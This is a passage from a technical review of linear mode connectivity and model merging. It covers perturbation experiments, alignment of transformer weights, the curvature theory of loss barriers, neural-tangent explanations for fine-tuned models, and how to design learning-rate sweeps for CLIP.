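In all of these experiments, the two runs differ at every step after the split, so it is hard to tell whether a barrier comes from the accumulated noise or from the state of the network when the noise began. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed the noise by training two copies with the same batches, the same augmentation and deterministic arithmetic, so that the copies would stay exactly identical if left alone. They then made one small change to the weights of one copy and trained both to the end.

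For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, nudging the initial weights by 0.01% of their scale produced a large barrier in training loss. So did changing a single weight by less than the rounding differences that ordinary hardware introduces. The same nudges had much less effect after only 0.5% of training, and by the halfway point only a nudge of about 10% of the initial scale produced any barrier. In practice, two runs from the same random weights don't stay identical long enough for the shared start to matter, which explains the earlier finding that identical random weights hardly help.

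Pretrained networks were far more robust to small perturbations than networks trained from scratch, at least in small vision experiments. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned two copies on CIFAR-10, perturbing one near the start of fine-tuning. The copies finished 39.4 apart after a perturbation of 0.001% of the initial scale and 40.4 apart after one a thousand times larger, so the distance barely depended on the size of the perturbation. They remained connected, with a training loss barrier of 0.00 in both cases. When fine-tuning began from a checkpoint taken 0.24% of the way through pretraining, the barriers looked more like those of networks trained from scratch.

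Ordinary fine-tuning probably produces barriers at least as large as these near-zero ones. When Kwok and colleagues compared the two designs on ResNet-20, a single small perturbation gave smaller barriers than training with fresh noise at every later step.

More pretraining did not always lower the barriers. MultiBERT, a text model with published checkpoints from throughout its pretraining, was fine-tuned on five language tasks. On two of them, QNLI and RTE, the final checkpoint gave larger barriers than checkpoints from 1% and 10% of the way through. On QNLI, the final checkpoint also gave the most accurate models, at 91% compared with 84% from the earliest one, so the checkpoint that gives the most accurate models is not always the best one for averaging. In experiments with OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, longer pretraining could also increase the barriers after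 fine-tuning on mathematics problems.

This also happens in vision models. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned several Vision Transformers (ViTs) on CIFAR-100, including one that had received extra training on ImageNet after its original pretraining. Its barriers were about ten times those of a same-sized model without the extra training. They speculate that a network can overfit its pretraining data and become brittle. The fine-tuning results average only two runs per setting, so they are better evidence that counterexamples exist than for any general rule about how much pretraining is too much.

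Starting from the same random weights is sufficient for linear mode connectivity only in very small networks. For image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, connectivity is a good default assumption, but its reliability depends on the checkpoint and the new task. Ordinary training noise can put text classifiers in different basins even when they are fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. The distance between two models does not reliably predict the barrier between them. Larger distances went with larger barriers in the ResNet experiments, but there was almost no relation between the two for MultiBERT on QNLI.

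Kwok and colleagues used a standard alignment method to reorder neurons in the ResNet-20 copies that had diverged, but the barriers stayed as high as before. For the fine-tuned ViT and MultiBERT models, the method left the neurons in their original order. The researchers acknowledge that a better search might do more, but there is little reason to expect permutation alignment to remove a barrier between two fine-tuned copies of one model.

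### Aligning models that do not share a start

For networks from separate random starts, on the other hand, some kind of alignment is normally unavoidable. Suppose a hidden layer has incoming weights W1 and biases b1, and the next layer has weights W2. If P is a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector, the replacement

W1 → P·W1, b1 → P·b1, W2 → W2·Pᵀ

reorders the hidden neurons without changing the network's output. The weight-matching method of Ainsworth and colleagues looks for the P that makes one network's incoming and outgoing weights as similar as possible to the other's. For one layer, with its neighbours held fixed, this is an assignment problem that a computer can solve exactly. Reordering one layer changes what its neighbours should match, so the method works through the layers repeatedly until the answer settles. It uses no data. An alternative, activation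 matching, pairs neurons that respond alike to the same inputs.

Permutation alignment can nearly remove the barrier between small image classifiers, as in Jordan and colleagues' ResNet-18 experiments, but it often fails in transformers, which can disguise the same function in more ways. An attention head, the part of a transformer that decides how much each token draws on the others, computes its scores from two weight matrices, W_Q and W_K. Only their product matters. For any invertible matrix M,

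(W_Q·M)(W_K·M⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q·M·M⁻¹·W_Kᵀ = W_Q·W_Kᵀ,

where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. Two heads can therefore do exactly the same thing with weights that look unrelated, and no reordering will make them match.

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, sorted these function-preserving transformations into four nested classes. The narrowest allows only reordering. The next also allows some neurons or attention heads to be split in proportion. The third allows rotations of the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to, and the widest allows any invertible matrix, as in the equation above. Their best-performing method first aligns the models by comparing weights, then trains the transformations by gradient descent to lower the loss of the interpolated models. They found the first linear paths with low or zero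 barriers between two independently trained ViTs or two independently trained GPT-2 language models.

Many recent language models allow fewer such transformations because they use rotary position encodings, which rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on each token's position. The rotation comes between W_Q and W_K, so M cancels only if it commutes with every such rotation. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, proved that, apart from special cases, this restricts M to rotating and scaling separate pairs of coordinates. For a head with 64 dimensions, M then has 64 free values instead of 4,096.

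Tran and colleagues also tested how much of a transformer they could re-initialise before alignment failed. When they re-initialised and retrained only the first attention layer, keeping the rest fixed, the aligned models were reliably connected. When they re-initialised the whole model, they found connectivity only on small datasets, and not on ImageNet or any of three large text datasets, despite extensive searches over head orders and random seeds. They note that a failed search can't prove that no good alignment exists, because there is no way to certify that the method found the best one.

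Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, got better results by training the alignment. They used pairs of public models with the same architecture and learned transformations for both models at once instead of fitting one to the other. The table gives the loss barrier above the endpoints' mean, measured on ImageNet for the ViTs and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for the language models.

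| Pair of models | Barrier before alignment | Barrier after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large | 6.47 | 0.66 |
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| HuggingFace, 1.8 billion | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 8.10 | 1.53 |

Weight matching alone barely helped these models. It left the ViT-Large barrier at 6.48 and raised the barriers for two of the Pythia pairs. This helps reconcile the results with those of Tran and colleagues, whose method also compares weights without using the task loss.

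ViT-Large still has an error barrier of about 15 points, since accuracy drops to 69.4% along the path between endpoints with 85.8% and 83.0%. For the OLMo pair, perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) rises from about 11 at the endpoints to 52 in the middle.

The language-model figures also have a baseline problem. Li and Shen trained the alignment on WikiText and measured the path on held-out WikiText. The transformations can't change what the endpoints compute, but they can change the models between them, which in effect get some extra training on that kind of text. For the largest Pythia pair, perplexity is about 13 at both ends, drops to 9.7 a tenth of the way along, and climbs to 15.7 at the midpoint. The loss at the midpoint is about 0.48 higher than at the dips on either side, more than twice the reported rise of 0.18.

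Li and Shen's own checks on other tasks gave similar results. The aligned midpoint of the 1-billion-weight Pythia pair correctly answered 64% of the science questions in the SciQ test, up from 36% without alignment but well below the original model's 84%. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense where guessing gives 50%, it scored 56%, compared with 71% for the original model.

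## Why solutions from one pretrained model often stay connected

Copies of one pretrained model usually stay connected after fine-tuning because the network's outputs change almost linearly along the line between them. Measurements support this for many vision models, but no theorem guarantees it for an ordinary fine-tuned network, and existing explanations of why it happens are only partial. This section starts with the geometry of the line because it shows exactly what a barrier requires.

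### The loss along a straight line

Suppose first that the loss is exactly quadratic, so that its Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, is the same everywhere. Let d = θ2 − θ1, let g be the gradient at θ1, and write L(α) for the loss at θ1 + αd. Then

L(α) = L(0) + α·gᵀd + ½α²·dᵀHd.

Setting α = 1 gives gᵀd = L(1) − L(0) − ½dᵀHd. Substituting this back gives

L(α) = (1 − α)L(0) + αL(1) − ½α(1 − α)·dᵀHd.

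The first two terms are the chord, the straight line between the endpoint losses. In the last term, dᵀHd is the curvature along the line multiplied by the squared distance between the models. The loss falls below the chord if the curvature is positive, and can rise above it only if the curvature is negative.

For example, take two models with losses of 0.30 and 0.34 that are 10 apart, with a curvature of 0.004 along the line between them. Then dᵀHd is 0.004 × 10² = 0.4, and the last term at the midpoint is 0.4/8 = 0.05. The chord's midpoint is 0.32, so the averaged model has a loss of 0.27, lower than either endpoint's. With a curvature of −0.004, its loss would be 0.37, higher than both. At the same curvature, doubling the distance would quadruple the gap between the averaged model's loss and the chord.

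A quadratic bowl around a minimum curves upwards or is flat in every direction, so there is no loss barrier between two models inside it, however far apart they are.

In a real network the curvature changes along the path. For any twice-differentiable loss, the height of the midpoint above the chord is

L(½) − ½[L(0) + L(1)] = −½ ∫ min(s, 1 − s) · dᵀH(s)d ds, with s running from 0 to 1,

where H(s) is the Hessian at α = s. The curvature near the middle of the path counts most. If the curvature is never negative, the loss never exceeds the chord at any α, so every loss barrier needs negative curvature somewhere on the path. (ReLU networks also have kinks in their loss. A kink shaped like the ridge of a roof acts as negative curvature concentrated at one point.)

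*Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (Singh, Adilova and colleagues, 2024) uses the one-dimensional loss (θ + 1)²(θ − 1)² as an example. The loss is 0 at its two minima, θ = −1 and θ = 1, and 1 halfway between them. Its second derivative is 8 at each minimum and −4 halfway. Measuring the curvature only at the minima, which represent two trained models, would therefore not reveal the barrier between them.

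Singh and colleagues also estimate the barrier from the endpoint Hessians H1 and H2:

B(α) ≈ ½α(1 − α)·dᵀ[αH1 + (1 − α)H2]d.

This has the opposite sign to the quadratic result because it assumes that both endpoints are exact minima. If the loss is exactly quadratic, the line between two minima is flat, so dᵀHd is zero and the two formulas agree. For other losses, the estimate is at most the same order as the cubic error the formula leaves out, so the expansion doesn't determine the barrier's height. In the one-dimensional example, the formula gives 4 when the true barrier is 1. Singh and colleagues found that the estimates were roughly the right size for pairs of ResNet-20s trained on CIFAR-10, and that they matched well in a ResNet-18 when only one layer was interpolated at a time. The formula is a reasonable rule of thumb for fully converged models, but it can't predict a gain from averaging.

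If both endpoints were exact minima, the slope of the loss along the line between them would be zero at both ends. The curvature would then average to zero over the path, so the loss would be either flat along the whole path or negatively curved somewhere. A loss that curves upward along the whole path, as in the example with 0.27, is therefore possible only if at least one endpoint is off its minimum. Fine-tuned models are often off the minimum of the training loss, because runs stop early and SGD noise keeps the weights moving, and they are generally off the minimum of the test loss.

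### Why a network's outputs bend

Cross-entropy and squared loss are convex functions of the network's output scores, which means that averaging two sets of scores never gives a higher loss than the average of the two losses. If the scores changed exactly linearly with α, there could be no loss barrier. For one training example with scores f(α) and loss ℓ(f), the curvature along the path is

L″ = f′ᵀ(∇²ℓ)f′ + ∇ℓᵀf″.

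The first term can't be negative because of convexity. The second term can be, but it is zero if the scores are linear between the endpoints (f″ = 0). Explaining connectivity therefore requires explaining why the scores of fine-tuned networks are so close to linear there.

When the scores change linearly between two models, the loss cannot rise above the chord, but the error can. The averaged scores are highest for the correct class whenever both endpoints classify the image correctly. If only one endpoint is right, the averaged prediction matches that of the more confident endpoint. Two models that are each wrong on a different 10% of the images, and far more confident when wrong than when right, could therefore average to a model that is wrong on 20%.

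Outputs bend mainly because a network multiplies its layers together. Take two models, each with two layers and no ReLUs, with weights A1 and A2 in one and B1 and B2 in the other. The mixture computes

[(1 − α)A2 + αB2][(1 − α)A1 + αB1] = (1 − α)A2A1 + αB2B1 − α(1 − α)(B2 − A2)(B1 − A1).

The first two terms on the right are the linear mixture of what the two models compute. The last is the bend, which has the same form as the error term for mismatched heads. Because it is the product of two differences, it shrinks quickly as the models get closer. Suppose fine-tuning moves an incoming weight of 1 to 1.2 in one copy and 0.8 in the other, and an outgoing weight of 3 to 3.3 and 2.7. For an input of 1, the copies output 3.96 and 2.16, which average to 3.06. The averaged network outputs 1 × 3 = 3, only about 2% below that average, although fine-tuning changed the weights by 20% and 10%. In the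 swapped-neuron example, where the differences were as large as the weights, the same term cut a score from 3 to 1.5.

### Small displacement

The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning doesn't move the weights far. It predicts that barriers shrink roughly with the square of the distance between the models. In a survey of model merging, Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, express this as a bound. If no curvature in the landscape is larger in size than M, then

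L(½) − ½[L(0) + L(1)] ≤ (M/8)·‖d‖².

They assume that both models are near stationary points, but the integral above gives the same bound without that assumption. It requires only that the curvature never falls below −M.

The bound is correct but too loose to be of much use for real networks. The two clip-art models of Neyshabur and colleagues were 178 apart, so with M = 1 the bound allows the loss to rise by nearly 4,000, while guessing evenly among the 345 classes gives a loss of only 5.8. To guarantee a rise of less than 0.1, M would have to be below 0.000025. Song and Zheng take the bound to show why a shared start is critical, but it doesn't explain the flat paths found at these distances. Those paths are flat because the curvature along the line between the models is not strongly negative, which can't be determined from the distance between them.

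Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, tested a version of this idea for model outputs. They proved that, for a network with a single output, the output between two models departs from linearity by at most ½α(1 − α)·λ·‖d‖², plus cubic terms, where λ bounds the size of the output's Hessian. They found that this quantity correlated strongly with the measured departure.

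Distance matters, but it is not enough to predict a barrier, as the chest X-ray models and MultiBERT showed. It also matters where the weights move. Neyshabur and colleagues found that two fine-tuned models differ more in the later layers than in the early ones, and that the later layers are also more sensitive to changes in their weights. A single distance for the whole network doesn't show which layers changed or how sensitive they are.

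### The neural tangent regime

A more specific explanation is that fine-tuning stays close enough to the pretrained weights θ0 for a first-order Taylor expansion to describe the network:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ0) + ∇f(x; θ0)·(θ − θ0).

This is called lazy training, or training in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. The kernel, ∇f(x; θ0)·∇f(x′; θ0), measures how much a training step on input x′ changes the output for x. In this regime the outputs are linear in the weights in every direction, so averaging the weights is the same as averaging the outputs. Because the loss is convex in the outputs, there is no loss barrier.

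Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022), in *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, proposed lazy training as the reason for a flat path they found. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 Large on positive film reviews and another on negative ones. As they interpolated from the negative copy to the positive one, the generated text changed smoothly from negative to positive while perplexity stayed stable. In a related test, they moved the pretrained model along the difference between the two copies. The results were almost identical to those from combining the models' output scores, as expected if outputs are nearly linear in the weights. However, the test was easy because the learning rate was 10⁻⁶, the lowest they tried, and each copy trained for only 1,000 steps. They also measured perplexity by having a larger GPT-2 score the generated text, which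 rewards ordinary-sounding text and isn't the loss on held-out reviews.

The regime also has a consequence that is easier to check: if it holds, inserting the fine-tuned weights into the Taylor expansion gives a model that performs about as well as the fine-tuned model itself. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) reports that fine-tuning often behaves this way across 14 language-understanding tasks when each input includes a meaningful prompt. Those experiments used few training examples and a single language model, and some tasks did not show the behaviour.

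In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) found that ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP leaves the linear regime. They fine-tuned vision transformers of three sizes on eight classification tasks, including satellite images, traffic signs and car models, then inserted the resulting weights into the Taylor expansion. At every size, the expansion was much less accurate than the fine-tuned model itself. Their published ratios imply that average single-task accuracy dropped from about 93% to 70% for the smallest model and from about 96% to 84% for the largest.

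They then added the displacements from all eight tasks to the pretrained weights to make a single model. With the smallest transformer, this model was 71.4% accurate, but adding the same displacements in the Taylor expansion gave only 57.1%. The nonlinear part of the network therefore contributes to the accuracy of combined models as well as single ones. This experiment combined different tasks, so it doesn't measure the barrier between two copies fine-tuned on the same task.

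Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning departs from linearity as a penalty for leaving the pretrained weights gets weaker. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026), they trained low-rank adapters on RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million weights. These are their results on SST-2, a sentiment task:

| Penalty strength | Distance from the starting weights | Gap between the real and the linearised model's outputs | Accuracy |
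|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |

A strong penalty keeps the model closer to its linear version but lowers accuracy somewhat. The gap between the two doesn't grow steadily with distance, however. When the penalty drops from 1 to 0.1, the distance triples but the gap hardly changes, and with no penalty the gap falls. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that models depart further from linearity when regularisation is weaker, which fits most of the table but not its last row.

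There is less evidence for larger language models. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) reports measurements on LLaMA-3-8B that support lazy behaviour, as part of a theory that applies the NTK regime to the output head. This behaviour may not hold for every way of fine-tuning that model.

### Models can be connected without being lazy

Averages of fine-tuned CLIP models often do better than the individual models, even though the CLIP results seem to rule out averaging. Both can be true because the Taylor expansion has to be accurate all the way from the pretrained weights to a fine-tuned model, while averaging only needs the outputs to be nearly linear between the two fine-tuned models.

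A network's output can be linear between two fine-tuned models even when it is not linear between the pretrained model and either of them. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and its output is a² + b. Both pretrained weights are 0. Fine-tuning moves one copy to (1, 0.2) and the other to (1, −0.2), so their outputs are 1.2 and 0.8. Averaging their weights gives (1, 0), where the output is 1, the average of the two outputs. But the first-order Taylor expansion at the pretrained weights is just b, so it predicts 0.2 and −0.2 and misses the 1 that a² adds to each output. Both copies have the same value of a, so only b changes between them, and the output is linear in b.

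The distances between the clip-art models showed that real fine-tuned models also share part of their movement. Each of those models is about 157 from the pretrained weights. By simple geometry, their average is about 129 from the pretrained weights but only 89 from each model. If the outputs curved equally strongly in the relevant directions, the departure from linearity at the midpoint would be (89/157)², or about a third, of the error in the Taylor expansion. The curvature may also be lower between the models than along the shared part of their movement, but we can't determine that from these distances.

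Zhou and colleagues measured linearity between fine-tuned models directly. They say that two models θi and θj have cross-task linearity if, at every layer l and for every α,

f⁽ˡ⁾(αθi + (1 − α)θj) ≈ αf⁽ˡ⁾(θi) + (1 − α)f⁽ˡ⁾(θj),

where f⁽ˡ⁾ is the vector of features that the layer produces. In other words, mixing the weights has nearly the same effect as mixing the features at each layer. They tested this by comparing the direction and the length of the two sides for each input. They used small networks trained on rotated digits, ResNet-18s pretrained and fine-tuned on separate groups of CIFAR-100 classes, and public vision and text transformers. The directions were nearly the same, and the ratio of the lengths was close to 1. The features of the two fine-tuned models themselves usually differed much more, so the match wasn't just a result of comparing identical models.

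These results cover the same kind of models that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues studied, since both groups followed or reused an earlier CLIP fine-tuning setup. Zhou and colleagues also took CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet with different hyperparameters and combined them three at a time. The accuracy of the weight-averaged model correlated with the accuracy from averaging the three models' output scores, and its features were close to the average of their features. Together, the two papers are the best evidence that fine-tuned models can leave the neural tangent regime and still perform well when their weights are averaged.

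Zhou and colleagues say that their models fine-tuned on different tasks have linear features but lack linear mode connectivity. This is partly because their definition of linear mode connectivity requires the endpoints to have equal loss, and a model fine-tuned on one task usually does badly on another. If the loss barrier is instead measured relative to the chord, the straight line between the endpoint losses, exact linearity at the output layer rules out a barrier even when those losses differ.

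Cross-task linearity is closer to a precise description of connectivity than to a cause of it. At the output layer, it means that the scores change almost linearly as the weights move in a straight line from one model to the other. It is also approximate, and a small error in the features can change the predicted class for an image near the boundary between two classes. It cannot hold for every pair of fine-tuned models, because some pairs, including some of the text classifiers described earlier, have a loss barrier between them. Since the loss is convex in the scores, a barrier implies that the scores do not change linearly.

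Zhou and colleagues tested what strengthens the linearity, which is more useful for finding a cause. They pretrained ResNet-18s for between 0 and 20 epochs, then fine-tuned them for 10, and found that the features became more linear as pretraining got longer. Varying the fine-tuning from 0 to 20 epochs with the pretraining fixed had only a small effect. Making the fine-tuning data more like the pretraining data also increased linearity, but making the two fine-tuning tasks more like each other made little difference.

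### Width and spare parameters

Width could keep outputs nearly linear in the weights because in a very wide network each weight needs to change only slightly to change the output. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) summarises theory showing that the Taylor expansion stays accurate throughout training for infinitely wide networks that start from random weights and use squared loss. For pretrained language models, the support is only empirical.

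Experiments partly support the prediction. Rofin and colleagues cite Entezari and colleagues, who found lower barriers in wider networks and higher ones in deeper networks. The CLIP results are also consistent with the prediction, since the largest transformer lost much less accuracy than the smallest in the Taylor expansion. But the largest transformer is also deeper, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width.

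Width can't be the whole explanation, because a network has the same width before and after pretraining. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated their eight-task experiment with transformers that had random starting weights. The smallest averaged 48.5% accuracy on single tasks, but the model with all eight displacements added scored 5.5%, compared with 5.3% before any training. They also trained linearised versions, whose outputs are exactly linear in their weights, from random weights. These averaged 27.8% on single tasks and 3.8% after addition. Linearity guarantees low loss between two solutions to the same task, but it doesn't stop different tasks from interfering when their displacements are added.

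A related explanation is that large networks have more weights than they need. In the neural tangent regime, fitting n training examples with C scores each means solving nC linear equations in the p weights. If p is larger than nC and the equations have a solution, the solutions form a flat set with at least p − nC dimensions, and the straight line between any two of them stays in the set. Two runs in this regime that both fit the data perfectly would therefore have zero training loss everywhere on the line between them.

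Spare weights give each solution many flat directions, but those directions connect two models only if the models start in the same region. Song and Zheng describe the minima of a heavily overparameterised network as a connected and often convex set, but this can't be true of the whole weight space. At ordinary widths, averaging a network with a copy whose neurons have been reordered usually doesn't give another good network.

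### Wide regions from large-scale pretraining

Singh and colleagues describe the landscape as a mountainside with ridges at different heights. They tracked the training error between two copies of a ResNet-20 throughout training. Copies that split at the start had a wide ridge between them from then on. Copies that split a few epochs later went downhill together at first, and a lower ridge appeared between them within 10 to 20 epochs. On this view, pretraining takes a network past the high ridges before fine-tuning begins. This picture fits the splitting experiments well, but it describes the barriers without explaining what produces them.

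Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked for such regions in large language models. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, they added random noise to every weight of several models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion weights, then tested general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. Scores hardly changed until the noise reached a certain size, then collapsed. The stable region was wider in larger models and grew during pretraining. For Qwen2.5-7B on the safety test, they concluded with 99% confidence that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight left the score unchanged in more than 90% of random directions.

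If two fine-tuned models both lay well inside such a region, low error between them would be no surprise. But random noise tests a typical direction, and fine-tuning doesn't move in a typical direction. When Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction instead, even a very short step destroyed the model's abilities. Fine-tuning came somewhere in between:

- Moving towards an official Qwen variant trained on similar data gave almost the same curve as random noise.
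- Moving towards a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, gave a narrower and sharper one.
- Ten steps of training on harmful examples gave a direction in which safety collapsed while mathematics, coding and general knowledge stayed intact.

The flat regions also depend on how the models are scored. Chen and colleagues counted each answer as right or wrong, and they note that scores based on likelihood change smoothly, with no flat floor. Their result therefore applies to error and much less to loss. They also didn't interpolate between pairs of models fine-tuned separately on the same task, so they didn't measure connectivity itself.

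Chen and colleagues pretrained one version of a small GPT-2 with random noise added to its weights at each step. The noise widened the model's stable region, and the model then lost less of its earlier ability when they fine-tuned it on Alpaca. This is better evidence than a correlation because they changed the width of the region deliberately. A useful follow-up would test whether pairs fine-tuned from the noise-trained model also have lower barriers.

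The evidence best fits a region around each pretrained checkpoint, whose shape depends on how the checkpoint was trained and on the direction in which fine-tuning moves. The barriers between separately pretrained language models showed that pretraining alone doesn't create one region that all models share. Rofin and colleagues got similarly poor results when they interpolated between DistilGPT-2, a small language model, and a model of the same architecture that they trained from scratch. More pretraining isn't always better, as the vision transformer with extra ImageNet training showed.

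### What the theorems assume

The general results at the start of this section show that a loss barrier needs negative curvature and that linear scores rule out a barrier. It is harder to prove that fine-tuning produces networks that meet the conditions of these results. Existing theorems come close in several ways, but none proves it completely.

| Result | Main assumptions | Gap for ordinary fine-tuning |
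|---|---|---|
| The Taylor expansion stays accurate throughout training, as summarised in *Curvature-Guided LoRA* | Infinite width, random starting weights, squared loss | Real models have finite width and pretrained weights, and usually train with cross-entropy |
| A penalty for leaving the pretrained weights limits the gap from the linearised model (Rahimi Afzal and colleagues) | Squared loss, gradient descent, smooth outputs near the pretrained weights | The limit keeps growing with training time, and most fine-tuning uses no such penalty |
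| Low output curvature and a short distance give nearly linear outputs (Zhou and colleagues) | One output, three derivatives | The leftover cubic terms may be large at realistic distances, and ReLU networks have kinks |
| Very wide networks trained with SGD are linearly connected with high probability, a proof by Ferbach and colleagues that Song and Zheng describe | Two layers, sufficient width | Fine-tuned models are much deeper |
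| A model that tolerates random noise keeps its score after fine-tuning (Chen and colleagues) | Scores between 0 and 1, averaged over noisy copies of the model | The guarantee covers only tiny displacements |

The last gap is very large. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues use noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 per weight, which gives a total length of about 250 across 7 billion weights. Starting from a safety score of 90%, their formula guarantees only about 50% once fine-tuning has moved the weights by a total of 0.004. This guarantee is much weaker than the experimental results because it has to hold even if the weights move in the worst possible direction.

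If the Taylor expansion is fine-tuned instead of the original model, the loss between two fine-tuned solutions is guaranteed not to rise above the chord, because the expansion's outputs are exactly linear in its weights. The error still can. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that training linearised CLIP models directly recovered most of the accuracy lost by inserting ordinary fine-tuned weights into them, but increased the computation by a constant factor. Ordinary fine-tuned models have no such guarantee, so the loss and error along the line between them still have to be measured.

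## How to run a learning-rate sweep, and what sweeps on CLIP found

Copies of CLIP average well when both are fine-tuned with AdamW at learning rates up to about 3·10⁻⁵. Above that, the two most detailed studies seem to disagree. Wortsman and colleagues found that 10⁻⁴ produces a high error barrier on ImageNet. In *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025) found that on satellite images 10⁻⁴ gave the largest gain from averaging of any rate they tried. The two results are hard to compare, largely because of how each sweep was set up.

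### Designing the sweep

A sweep that can show the effect of the learning rate on connectivity has five steps:

1. Fix the pretrained weights, the starting head, the dataset and its split, the optimiser and the shape of the schedule. Keep the batch size, weight decay, momentum and augmentation fixed too.
2. Choose peak learning rates about a factor of three apart, such as 10⁻⁶, 3·10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵, 3·10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ and 3·10⁻⁴.
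3. Train at least three seeds at each rate, long enough for all rates to reach a similar training loss.
4. Measure the linear path between models trained at the same rate, and between models trained at different rates.
5. Plot endpoint accuracy, midpoint accuracy and the chord barrier against the rate, on a logarithmic axis, with one mark for each run or pair.

Steps of a factor of ten are too coarse. In the ImageNet experiments below, 10⁻⁵ was among the best rates and 10⁻⁴ was too high, so a sweep in powers of ten would skip every rate in between. The sweep should also include a rate that is clearly too low and one that is clearly too high. If the highest rate tested gives the best result, an even higher one might have been better.

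Training length is the hardest thing to control. If every run gets the same number of epochs, runs at low learning rates may stop before they have fitted the data, and their models will look alike because none has moved far from its starting point. If every run continues to the same training loss, the low-rate runs need many more steps, so the effects of learning rate and training length are hard to separate. Matching the training loss is better for studying converged models, but running both designs at two or three of the rates would show how much the choice matters.

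Most fine-tuning schedules lower the learning rate to nearly zero by the last step, so a run stopped as soon as it reaches the target loss still has a high rate and changing weights. It is better to find a suitable length for each rate with a pilot run, then run the whole schedule over that length. Augmentation and dropout raise the training loss, so both should be off when comparing the loss across rates.

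Training length, like the learning rate, can affect merging. *CABS+* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models on different tasks, merged them, and varied the two settings separately. The merged model's average accuracy varied by 2.2 percentage points across a fiftyfold range of learning rates, and by 1.2 points between 1 and 10 epochs of training, with the best result at 3 epochs. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) measured loss barriers directly, between pairs of language models fine-tuned with low-rank adapters. The barriers grew as training got longer, but stayed below 0.35 even at five times the reference length.

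Six learning rates with three seeds each make 18 models and 153 possible pairs, of which only 18 have equal rates. Evaluating all 153 takes little compute compared with training on a large dataset, but anyone short of time can test the equal-rate pairs first, then add pairs with neighbouring rates and a few with distant ones.

When two models are fine-tuned at different learning rates, their average can be mostly the high-rate model with its change from the pretrained weights halved. Suppose the high-rate run moves 10 units from the pretrained weights and the low-rate run moves 1 unit at right angles to it. The average is then 5 units along the first direction and only 0.5 along the second. The line between the two models runs almost straight from the high-rate model back to the pretrained weights, so a barrier on it may have little to do with the low-rate model. Measuring the path from each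 fine-tuned model to the pretrained model, with the same head on both, would show whether this is happening.

The three quantities in step 5 should be plotted together because each can mislead by itself. Midpoint accuracy equals the endpoints' mean accuracy plus the midpoint gain, so the averaged model can be poor despite a large gain if the endpoints are poor. Similarly, a small barrier isn't useful if both endpoints are poor. Choosing the best learning rate from this plot, like choosing the best α, requires separate validation data.

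### Pairs of CLIP models on ImageNet

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of CLIP ViT-B/32, a vision transformer that divides each image into patches 32 pixels wide. They trained on ImageNet for 10 epochs (about 25,000 steps) with AdamW, a cosine schedule and batches of 512 images. They limited augmentation to random crops that kept at least 90% of the image. Every run started with the same zero-shot head.

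One model was fine-tuned at a learning rate of 3·10⁻⁵ and paired with a second, trained either at the same rate with a different seed or at 3·10⁻⁶. Training loss and test error were mapped over the plane through the pretrained model and the two fine-tuned ones. For both pairs, the contours formed a single basin. None of the three models was at the basin's lowest point, and the most accurate weights tended to lie between the fine-tuned models. The same was true of test error on five altered versions of the task, including sketches and photographs of objects in unusual positions.

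In an appendix, Wortsman and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second learning rate ten times larger instead of ten times smaller, or 3·10⁻⁴. This time the error increased on the path between the two models. The difference was large enough that they switched from logarithmic to linear contour levels to plot it.

The high learning rate itself evidently matters for this barrier. A tenfold difference in rates can't explain it, since 3·10⁻⁵ and 3·10⁻⁶ also differ by a factor of ten and had no barrier. But the experiment pairs the high-rate model only with a moderate-rate one, so it doesn't show whether two models trained at 3·10⁻⁴ would be connected to each other. It also shows only individual runs, so it doesn't measure variation across seeds.

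A larger set of models gives the same general pattern. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 72 copies of the same CLIP model with randomly chosen settings, including rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and drew random pairs from them. For each pair they compared the model with averaged weights to an ensemble, which runs both models and averages their output scores. The higher of the two learning rates was a good guide to the result:

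| Higher rate in the pair | Averaged weights compared with the ensemble | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | About the same | Below the best for both |
| Moderate | Both do well | High for both |
| High | Averaged weights do worse | Below the moderate-rate pairs for both |

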